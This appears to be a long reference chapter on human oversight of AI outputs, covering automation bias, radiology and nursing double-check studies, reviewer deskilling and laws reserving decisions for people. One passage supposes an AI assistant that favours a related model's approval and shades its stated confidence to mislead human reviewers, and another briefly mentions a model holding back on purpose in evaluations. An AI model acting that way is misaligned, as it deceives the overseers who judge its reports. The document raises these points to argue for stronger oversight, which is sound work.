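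This suggests that the company should hide the tool's assessment of an uncertain case from the officer if it is based only on the report and transcripts she has also read, because it is likely to mislead her about as often as it helps. If the tool has done something she has not, such as rerunning the tests or comparing the logs with those of fifty earlier evaluations, she should see the result. It would be better to show her the finding itself ("a fifth of the tool calls returned nothing") than a score that combines it with evidence she already has.

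The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little weight. In the second experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the neglect in this study almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. This fits the corrected weights in the radiology experiment. A company that wants its staff to make better use of AI output should probably start by showing them how often they themselves are wrong.

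People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This had little effect on average accuracy, because confident predictions were usually right. But an organisation that wants to catch the AI's confident mistakes needs reviewers to look hardest at these cases, which is a reason to hide the score from the reviewers who check them.

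People also add less in this experiment as the AI improves. The researchers estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. People would still receive a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Anyone can look up whether these statements are true, so the result may not hold for judgments that nobody can check.

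### What a person is worth at a given price

Agarwal and colleagues' radiology policy uses only the algorithm's prediction to decide who handles a case. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the first group of 159 radiologists and let the policy take the X-ray itself into account. They trained a small neural network to estimate how close each of the three options would come to the panel's verdict, then applied it to 65 X-rays not used in training.

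Each option scores 1 minus its error, less a fixed penalty if it uses a radiologist. A penalty of 0.02 means that consulting a radiologist is 2% as bad as giving a completely wrong answer. The table shows how many of the 65 X-rays went to the AI alone, to an unaided radiologist and to a radiologist with the AI's prediction.

| Cost of a radiologist | Airspace opacity: AI / unaided / assisted | Cardiomediastinal abnormality: AI / unaided / assisted |
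|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 39 / 22 | 14 / 4 / 47 |
| 0.02 | 30 / 29 / 6 | 64 / 0 / 1 |
| 0.05 | 60 / 5 / 0 | 65 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.10 | 65 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 0 / 0 |

At a cost of 0.02, the policy used a radiologist in 54% of cases for airspace opacity but in only 1.5% for the other diagnosis. At 0.10, it used none. If a reading costs $10, a cost of 0.10 means that a completely wrong answer costs $100, which roughly matches the point below which Agarwal and colleagues would leave nearly everything to the AI. (The two papers measure errors differently, so the match is only approximate.)

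The diagnoses differ because the same radiologists, reading the same images with the same algorithm, improved the score for airspace opacity but not for cardiomediastinal abnormality. For airspace opacity, the AI alone scored 0.697, and the policy scored 0.795 when radiologists' time was free. Radiologists added about 0.1 per case, so it makes sense that the policy stopped using them when they cost that much. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the AI alone scored 0.768. When radiologists' time was free, the policy used them in 79% of cases and still scored 0.768. Radiologists who always saw the AI's prediction scored only 0.743.

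A single decision about an evaluation report may involve several such questions. The colleague may be good at noticing that a model's tools failed but poor at judging whether the model held back on purpose. A company that measured only his overall catch rate could keep him on questions where he adds nothing. However, sixty-five X-rays are too few to determine the exact shares. Gao and colleagues also left out the conditions with clinical history, the one addition that had reliably helped the radiologists.

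Price also matters less in the officer's case than in radiology. A $1,500 review that guards against a $1 million loss has a relative cost of 0.0015, far below any nonzero cost in the table. At that price, the company should ask whether the reviewer improves the decision and whether it has enough reviewers.

### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

The third group in the radiology experiment read each patient's case without the AI and then with it, which is close to judgment-first review. Giving an answer first did not change the AI's effect on their errors compared with the first group. The estimated difference was zero, with a standard error of 0.008 against an average error of 0.21. Answering first also did not reduce the AI's influence, as this group moved towards the algorithm's predictions about as far as the others did.

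An earlier study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), did find an influence on behaviour. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, some of them after recording a provisional answer. Those who recorded one agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Whether that helps depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right when they disagree. Those who recorded an answer were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Organisations that use judgment-first review to find disagreements worth investigating should therefore not rely on the reviewer to request an inquiry, because she may see no need to involve anyone else.

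Gao and colleagues ran a sharper test by simulating what happens when the AI gets worse. Their data came from more than 30,000 interactions in which people gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. They used these to build a model of how people respond to advice, then ran it with progressively less accurate AI on one task about art and another about sarcasm.

| Task and quality of advice | AI alone | Person's final answer |
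|---|---|---|
| Art, original advice | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Art, degraded advice | 69.8% | 69.5% |
| Art, badly degraded advice | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| Sarcasm, original advice | 77.6% | 72.2% |
| Sarcasm, degraded advice | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Sarcasm, badly degraded advice | 63.1% | 67.3% |

People who answered first were still less accurate than the AI when its advice was good and more accurate than it when its advice was bad, but the amount of protection varied a lot. On sarcasm, the AI's accuracy fell by 14.5 points and people's by only 4.9. On art, the AI's fell by 18.1 points and people's by 15.0, so answering first gave them little protection. The simulation assumes that people respond to bad advice as they responded to good advice. Real reviewers might notice the AI's decline and become warier, or they might miss it because they had grown used to a reliable tool.

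Gao and colleagues' last experiment suggests another use for the first answer. People estimated house prices, and a policy could then accept the estimate, use the prediction of either of two AI models, or ask the person to revise the estimate after seeing AI advice. The best single choice for all houses was one of the AI models, with an average error of 13.4%. A policy that chose separately for each house cut this to 10.5% and asked for a revision in under 3% of cases. When revisions became expensive, the policy stopped requesting them and its error barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing among the original human estimate and the two AI predictions. It may therefore be worth keeping the first answer as an option, although part of the gain could come from switching between the two models.

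The organisation still has to know which answer to choose. The house-price policy was trained to make this choice using actual sale prices. Shi and colleagues' 260 set-ups, described earlier, mostly relied on confidence and did slightly worse than the better of the two sources. An organisation can train a good rule for decisions that later prove right or wrong, but rarely for decisions with low verifiability. For those, it has to investigate disagreements instead of settling them by formula.

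This makes the officer's first written verdict as important to keep as her final one. If she writes "reject" and changes it to "accept" after seeing the tool's score, the company should send both versions to someone else before it acts. She may have been right to change her mind, but reviewers sometimes replace a correct unaided answer with a wrong one, as in Campagner and colleagues' clinical data. An organisation that keeps only the final answer can't know how often this happens. Recording the first verdict adds little work, since she has to read the material anyway.

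### Rare faults and assistants with an interest

These results are a limited guide to the officer's most serious decisions, partly because those decisions involve rarer problems. The radiology experiment used 324 patients, so a fault that affects one patient in a thousand had only a 28% chance of appearing at all. Even if unaided people are better at noticing something nobody has seen before, an average over ordinary cases might not show it.

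The stakes were also low, because the patients' doctors had treated them long before and no mistake could hurt anyone. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy and found no significant effect on their errors. Researchers can put any dollar value on a missed disease in the formula, but using the formula this way assumes that people judge a case worth $100,000 exactly as they judged one worth $10 in fees. A reviewer who knows that a release cannot be reversed might read more carefully, and might also block far more sound reports. No experiment here measures either change.

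The AI systems in these experiments also had nothing to gain from the answer. Gao and colleagues' simulation indicates how much an assistant with a stake in the answer could influence reviewers. By changing only how confident the advice looked, they raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 76.8% to 77.6% on the art task and from 72.2% to 73.3% on the sarcasm task. They chose the changes that helped people most, and they warn that such methods could also manipulate judgments. An AI system that favoured the approval of a related model could adjust how confident it sounds to mislead reviewers. Hiding its output prevents this, which is a reason to have people review some decisions about AI systems unassisted. Average accuracy does not capture this benefit, which has not been tested against an assistant that is actually trying to mislead.

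The kind of help matters too. A radiologist given a prediction of 35% still has the whole X-ray on the screen, but an officer given a one-page summary of 2,000 transcripts reads it in place of most of them. A radiologist who distrusts the prediction can check the image again in seconds, while an officer who distrusts the summary faces weeks of reading. The summary may therefore reduce her independence more than a prediction reduced the radiologists'. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for generative AI.

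## What records of real second checks show

People in an experiment carry out the checks that the researchers ask for, but staff in ordinary work may sign for a second check that hardly took place. Their habits may also change after a year or two with an AI tool. Hospitals are a good place to look for both problems, because many have for decades required a second nurse to check medicines, and some have used AI to read scans since 2019.

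### Medicines that two nurses sign for

Westbrook, Li and colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). The hospital required a second nurse to check most medicines independently. Its policy set out every step and barred the two nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check. Trained observers recorded what the nurses did. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

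The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses checked 36 of them (1%) independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) had a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence her, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and other doses had 71. Any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, and most were minor. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors after allowing for differences in patients, nurses and working conditions. The estimate is imprecise because so few doses went without a second check, and the odds of an error after a double check could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher. The time required is clearer, at 6.4 minutes for the second nurse per check, or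 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

A primed check is much like assisted review, except that the information beforehand comes from a colleague instead of an AI. A nurse who hears "five milligrams of morphine" before she looks at the syringe is in the same position as an officer who has read the tool's summary.

The nurses did somewhat better when they could choose whether to have a second check. The check was optional for 1,577 lower-risk doses, and they asked for one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they asked, although only seven of the checks were independent. One explanation is that nurses asked for help when they were unsure, since the least experienced asked most often. But less hurried nurses also asked more often, and the study could adjust only for the differences its observers had recorded. Still, it would cost an AI company little to let its officer request an unassisted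 second review whenever a report makes her uneasy, whatever the report's tier.

### How a check comes to exist on paper

The Sydney nurses ignored the part of their policy about independence even though the policy was clear. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which reports observations and interviews on children's wards, describes primed checking as a way to satisfy a rule that two registered nurses must sign, and calls the process "performative at best". The nurses lacked the time and staff for anything more. Some also thought a full check of a familiar drug was pointless, and one said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

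She is estimating p, the chance that the decision is wrong, and her reasoning makes some sense because a dose that was right for three shifts running is probably right again. An officer whose last thirty reports were sound will be tempted to reason the same way about the next one, even though a new model and new test software make the earlier reports much less informative.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, no second nurse nearby and a belief that the risk was low. Reminders, training and barcode systems increased the number of checks in some hospitals, but only four of the studies tested these measures. Zhao and colleagues also warn that researchers often measure adherence by counting documented checks, which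 may not have been independent. They recommend requiring independent checks only where the risk is higher, and giving staff the time and the second person they need.

An auditor therefore learns very little about d, the conditional catch rate, from two signatures. The Sydney hospital could have reported that nurses double-checked 93.5% of the doses covered by the rule, although they did the check the policy described for only 1%. An AI company that relies on unassisted review needs better evidence than a sign-off. It could log which transcripts the colleague opened and block his access to the AI's output until he has recorded a verdict. It can also track how often he objects. If he normally objects to one report in ten, the chance that he would object to none of fifty in a row is about 1 in 200, so a run that long is worth investigating.

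### Whether a real independent check helps

The Sydney study had too few independent checks to test them. Earlier research adds little evidence. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One showed fewer errors with double checks, one showed no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. None measured harm to patients.

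Some of the null results come from small samples. The good-quality study that found no significant difference was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. In it, 33% of the pairs told to double-check caught a planted dose error, compared with 9% of those told to single-check, but with so few pairs that gap could be due to chance. Koyama and colleagues add that a second check might also prevent rare but catastrophic errors, and that evidence of such cases is difficult to find.

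The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on drug safety, continues to recommend independent checks for selected high-risk medicines, and replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, includes a 1998 study of pharmacies in its list of supporting studies. In that study, an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors and cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Dispensing is unusually easy to verify, though, because pharmacists can compare a filled prescription with a written order.

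Results from a pediatric intensive care unit are less encouraging. In *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a unit that stopped requiring independent double checks. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the data covered 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs over 40 months. Double-checking did not lower the rate of medication events, the length of stay or mortality, and it took 9.7 minutes per dose, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check. If many of the unit's "independent" checks were primed, as in Sydney, this result is weak evidence about checks that are truly independent.

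A randomised simulation published in March 2026 directly compared single checks with independent double checks. It paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and gave them 640 chances to catch errors planted in medicines. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 77.7%.

Nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors and pairs missed 22.3%, so the second nurse in effect caught about a third of what one nurse would have missed. She would have caught about two thirds if the nurses' misses had been independent. In the THERP formula from the section on safety standards, this gives a rough dependence (d) of 49%, almost exactly the "high" level suggested there as a cautious assumption for a careful unassisted reviewer.

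The nurses' shared blind spots are only part of the reason. Some nurses also checked less carefully when they knew someone would check after them. Those with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors working alone than as the first of two checkers. Pairs of these nurses caught 67% of errors, compared with 73% for one working alone. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the second check helped. Among more experienced nurses, pairs caught 82.5% and single checkers 63.2%, so the second check removed about half of the misses.

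A second review can make the first one worse. If the officer knows a colleague will read every report she accepts, she may skim. A company could avoid some of this by not telling her which reports will get a second reading, although everyone will know that the few gravest ones will. It should also have an experienced colleague do the second reading, even if a junior one has more time.

### Breast scans with one reader or two

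The MASAI trial in Sweden measured how many errors got through when breast screening used fewer second checks. Two radiologists normally read every scan there. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard or to a system in which an AI tool first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

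A team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University ran the trial. The team published the final detection and workload figures in 2025, and published the number of interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

| Result | Two radiologists without AI | AI score, then one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
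| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With the AI system, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This supports the claim that the AI system missed at most 20% more cancers than the old one, which was the trial's margin, but does not show that it missed fewer. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient.

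MASAI is a trial of assisted review, because radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's scores and, for suspicious scans, its marks on the image. Two unassisted readers did no better than a system that mostly used one assisted reader, which is evidence against unassisted second readings as a general rule. The trial cannot show whether that one reader should see the AI's output, because the two groups differed in both the number of readers and the information they had. To separate these effects, a trial would have to send some low-scoring scans to a single radiologist who never saw the score.

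A company could copy the basic design by having one person read every evaluation report and adding a second reader only for those the tool rates as risky. This has the same problem as dividing cases by the AI's confidence, described earlier, because the tool's worst mistakes will be among the reports it rates as safe. MASAI included more than 100,000 women, enough to count such misses. A company with forty reports a year could not detect even a doubling of a small error rate, so it should not drop second readings of low-scoring reports based on MASAI alone.

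### Radiologists who stopped disagreeing

MASAI reports averages and doesn't show whether readers grew more deferential as the trial went on. The records of a large US hospital system show how disagreement with an AI tool changed over several years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analysed 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) between 2012 and 2024. The hospitals introduced the AI tool site by site from August 2019. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and showed the radiologist an alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

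In the first year, the radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. The median radiologist's rate eventually fell from around 20% to zero.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists learned that the tool was usually right or simply began to defer to it. They add that the hospitals' incentives, such as the fear of liability for a missed clot, may also have led radiologists to reject fewer alerts. The rejection rate alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are false. A radiologist who rejects 30 of the 100 must be wrong about at least 18. If she later rejects only 12, she may have learned to pick out the false ones, or she may be rejecting six false alerts and six true ones while accepting the other six false alerts.

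Follow-up scans give a hint of which is closer to the truth. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of the one on which the radiologist rejected the AI's finding. On the later scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65.4% of cases and that there was one in 30.8%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about two thirds of the rejections were right. If that was also true in the first year, about 20 of every 100 alerts that year were false. If the tool's accuracy and the mix of patients then stayed the same, radiologists in the second year, who rejected only 12 of every 100 alerts, would have accepted at least eight false ones.

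This would point to fading independence, but the evidence is very thin. The percentages imply only about 26 patients, spread over the whole period. Doctors order a second scan for patients who worry them, so these patients are not typical, and a new clot can form within 30 days. The radiologists who read the second scans also saw the AI's result, so even their agreement is not independent of it.

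The record also suggests that the radiologists kept checking the scans themselves. When the AI found no clot, they still diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases, and this share barely changed over five years. In these cases, a person may catch something the AI missed. But among those with a follow-up scan, 54% ended with the radiologist and the AI agreeing that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

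A reviewer's rejection rate also doesn't show how carefully she looks. Radiologists who opened the AI's highlighted image least often, for about 8% of alerts, rejected 19% of its positive findings. Those who opened it most often, for about 45%, also rejected 19%, while a group in between rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the tool and the second examined its evidence and found faults. A company that set its officer a target for overrides could not tell whether the officer met it by ignoring the tool or by examining its evidence.

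A hospital could settle the question by hiding the AI's result on a small random sample of scans each month and comparing the radiologists' verdicts with a panel's. If the unaided verdicts stayed accurate while overrides fell, learning would be the better explanation. The officer's company can do the same with a few old reports whose flaws it knows. It should start when it introduces the tool, so that it has early results to compare with later ones.

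### Whether reviewers can still work alone

The embolism records describe radiologists working with AI, but a reserved decision depends on what reviewers can do without it. The best-known evidence on this comes from the colonoscopy study that produced the figure quoted near the start for clinicians' loss of unaided tumour detection.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after doctors there began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After the AI arrived, doctors used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards, a drop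 of six percentage points, or about a fifth.

The study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations for the drop. The patients before and after were different people. Colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate before they had it. Such tools generally raise detection, so something else had probably changed as well. Loss of skill may explain part of the drop, but the study can't establish how much, and three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades.

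It would matter even if only part of it were real. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a colleague with a d of 0.3 was well worth having when each wrong acceptance cost $1 million. At $300,000 he is only just worth having, because the break-even d is about 0.28. If he lost a fifth of his ability to spot flaws, his d would fall to about 0.24. The company would then lose money on every review and could not tell from its records that anything had changed.

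Reviewers who handle reserved decisions therefore need regular unaided practice, for example on a few routine reports a month. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and other routines that preserve skill in the subject. They connect the problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. No study yet shows how much practice is enough, so the company has to keep testing its reviewers with planted flaws.

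Practice alone may not be enough for newcomers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the underlying skill. In the 2026 simulation, only experienced nurses improved the results of independent checks, and experienced reviewers all start as newcomers. If a company gives every new officer the AI tool on her first day, it may have nobody in five years who can do an unassisted review well.

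### Experts who rejected AI-run research

All these records come from medicine, where a later scan or a patient's illness often reveals the mistake. Peter Kirgis and colleagues looked at work that is much harder to verify in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

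This is some evidence that experts can catch failures even when no simple test would settle the matter. It weighs somewhat against the worry that human reviewers have nothing useful to judge from when work is hard to verify. An evaluation report on a new model is more like these research projects than like a chest scan, because someone has to decide whether the method answers the question at all.

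But two cases are too few to estimate a catch rate. If experts rejected only 22% of flawed work of this kind, they would still reject two out of two about one time in twenty. The experts also accepted nothing, so the cases don't show how often they would reject sound work. The original authors knew their questions far better than most reviewers would, and they may have preferred their own approach. The closest match the officer's company could choose would be a colleague who has designed and run a similar evaluation.

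## What laws and institutions already reserve for people

So far, the case for unassisted review has rested on the errors it catches. Lawmakers and institutions have also reserved decisions for people, often for other reasons. Some of their rules require a person to make the decision, and some require several people to confirm it, but very few require unassisted review.

### Decisions that seriously affect one person

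Many of these laws depend on how seriously a decision could affect an individual. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, if it is "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the result and ask for a human to step in, but the article doesn't prohibit that human from reading the system's score first.

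A token reviewer may not be enough, however. In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a company that supplies credit scores to lenders, the EU's highest court asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even when a loan officer had the power to decide otherwise. They add that an outsider can almost never prove that a person really made a decision. The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights campaign group.

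California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, protects people's jobs in a similar way. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", which the law does not define, a person must corroborate the decision. As the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains, the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

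This comes closer to unassisted review than Article 22 does, because it sends the reviewer back to the original material. But she already knows what the system recommended, and her task is to find support for it. An earlier draft, in an analysis for the California Legislature, called for "an independent investigation" but would still have let the investigator see the system's output.

SB 947 also leaves out many decisions. An employer needs no corroboration when the system recommends keeping someone, so the law protects workers but doesn't check whether the system wrongly recommends keeping them. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and promotions too, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Unions and employers can waive the law through a collective agreement that meets certain conditions,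 according to Mondaq's *California Passes No Robo Bosses Act*.

### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

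Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they find the duty weak. Suppliers may treat it as a requirement to print a warning, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload and other causes of the bias. The duty is hard to enforce because a single decision rarely shows whether the reviewer was biased. Experts would have to look for indirect signs, such as timestamps showing how quickly the reviewer approved each case. A warning against too much trust would also have done little to help the radiologists described earlier, who mostly went wrong by counting overlapping evidence twice.

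Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces on camera). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that an incorrect match has significant consequences. The preamble also allows one of the two to be the system's operator.

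Two confirmations can add less protection than they seem to, because both people may see the system's match before they judge. Suppose each person alone would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 9% of false matches. At the "high" level of dependence described in the section on safety standards, both would confirm 19.5%. The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those fields could lead to an arrest.

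None of these requirements applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses, including biometric identification. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed this date by sixteen months. For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the starting date is 2 August 2028.

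The act comes closest to judgment-first review in an exemption. A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it looks for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, teachers could grade essays first and then use AI to flag inconsistent grades. The exemption encourages this sensible order of work, but suppliers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that no authority checks this in advance and that it is unclear how anyone would prove the AI had no influence.

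### Nuclear weapons and AI releases

Irreversibility, the first of this reference's four criteria, best fits the commitments on nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises, and they don't bar AI from the warning systems a leader would rely on, so a president with ten minutes to respond could follow an AI's assessment completely without breaking them.

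A person reviewing a machine's verdict needs other evidence more than she needs to be kept from seeing the verdict. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar did not confirm it. He had seen the satellite system's report, but he could check it against the radar, which was a separate source.

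For decisions about AI systems, the main commitments so far are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The reported terms do not limit the evaluators' own use of AI, so an outside auditor could comply with them while relying on a model's summaries of its own transcripts.

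### Institutions that bar AI from a judgment

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibited judges in the state's lower courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. It reasoned that responsibility for a judgment lies entirely with the judge. Courts may still use approved AI tools for tasks such as translation if a person checks the results. A judge who decides a case without AI may therefore still rely on testimony that AI translated.

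In 2023, Canada's Federal Court made a more limited promise not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. If the software improved, the court would still have to consult the public, because the promise concerns what the public accepts as well as how often the software is right.

Some scientific reviewers face stricter rules. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The ban was mainly to protect confidentiality, because a reviewer who uploads an application cannot know where the text will end up. A tool that kept applications private would remove much of this objection, even if it made reviewers less independent.

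The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered two reviewing tracks in 2026 because researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use AI. Reviewers in the conservative track could not use AI language models. Those in the permissive track could use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to suggest the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The conference rejected hundreds of papers whose authors had broken the no-AI rule as reviewers, although such breaches are hard to detect reliably.

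| Rule | Main reason | What people must do | Without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Serious effect on one person | Take a real part in the decision, with exceptions | No |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Serious effect of a wrong match | At least two confirm | No |
| California SB 947 | Protection of workers | One corroborates | No |
| Nuclear commitments | Catastrophic, irreversible harm | Keep control of the decision | No |
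| Kerala's lower courts | Judges' responsibility | A judge decides | For findings and judgments only |
| NIH grant reviews | Confidentiality | Reviewers assess the application | Yes, for generative AI |
| ICML's conservative track | Disagreement among researchers | Reviewers assess the paper | Yes, for language models |

None of these rules exists mainly because people and AI make different errors. An organisation that wants unassisted review for that reason will find useful wording in the court and peer-review rules, but no evidence that the rule-makers measured what reviewers catch. Complying with the other rules won't by itself give the organisation an independent check, so it would have to add one.

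### How a required reviewer can make things worse

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies do harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to justify a flawed system. One possible example is HART, an algorithm that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating, according to EDPS. Their formal authority was therefore little evidence of a separate check, although, as with the embolism alerts, frequent agreement doesn't prove deference.

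A required reviewer can also take the blame for a system she does not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EDPS adds that reviewers may hesitate to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct. When the safety officer's tool gives a report 9 out of 10, for example, she can at least point to the score if she accepts the report and it turns out to be flawed. If she blocks the report and it turns out to be sound, she has to defend the delay alone.

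Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, uses the term "procedural theater" for oversight in which a person is responsible on paper but has little chance to judge. In his experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors in those answers. An agency that introduces such a system to save time may therefore weaken the human check it promised.

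Green proposes requiring the agency to show that both the algorithm and the human oversight work before it uses them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experiments could be the best standard but doubt that lawmakers will demand them for every high-risk system. Experiments would be more realistic for a few grave decisions, where an organisation could use the test with planted flaws described earlier.

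### Reasons other than catching errors

Defenders of human decisions can accept most of this criticism and still want a person to decide. Corrêa, in *Better together*, separates the claim that human oversight reduces bias and error from the claim that it provides accountability. Accountability means that a particular person must give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences if those reasons are bad. SB 947 takes a small step towards this by requiring the employer to name a contact who can give a dismissed worker more information. California's other new laws also aim to keep people legally responsible for consequential decisions, as Miller reported in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (2026). One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*,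 but still allows AI to advise.

Legitimacy is a separate reason to reserve decisions for people. A decision is legitimate if it comes from someone with a recognised right to make it, through a procedure that people accept. Juries have legitimacy but very little accountability, since in many countries jurors never explain a verdict and face no penalty for a bad one. A judge who signed an AI's ruling would be accountable for it, but the losing side could fairly object that the person appointed to judge the case had not judged it.

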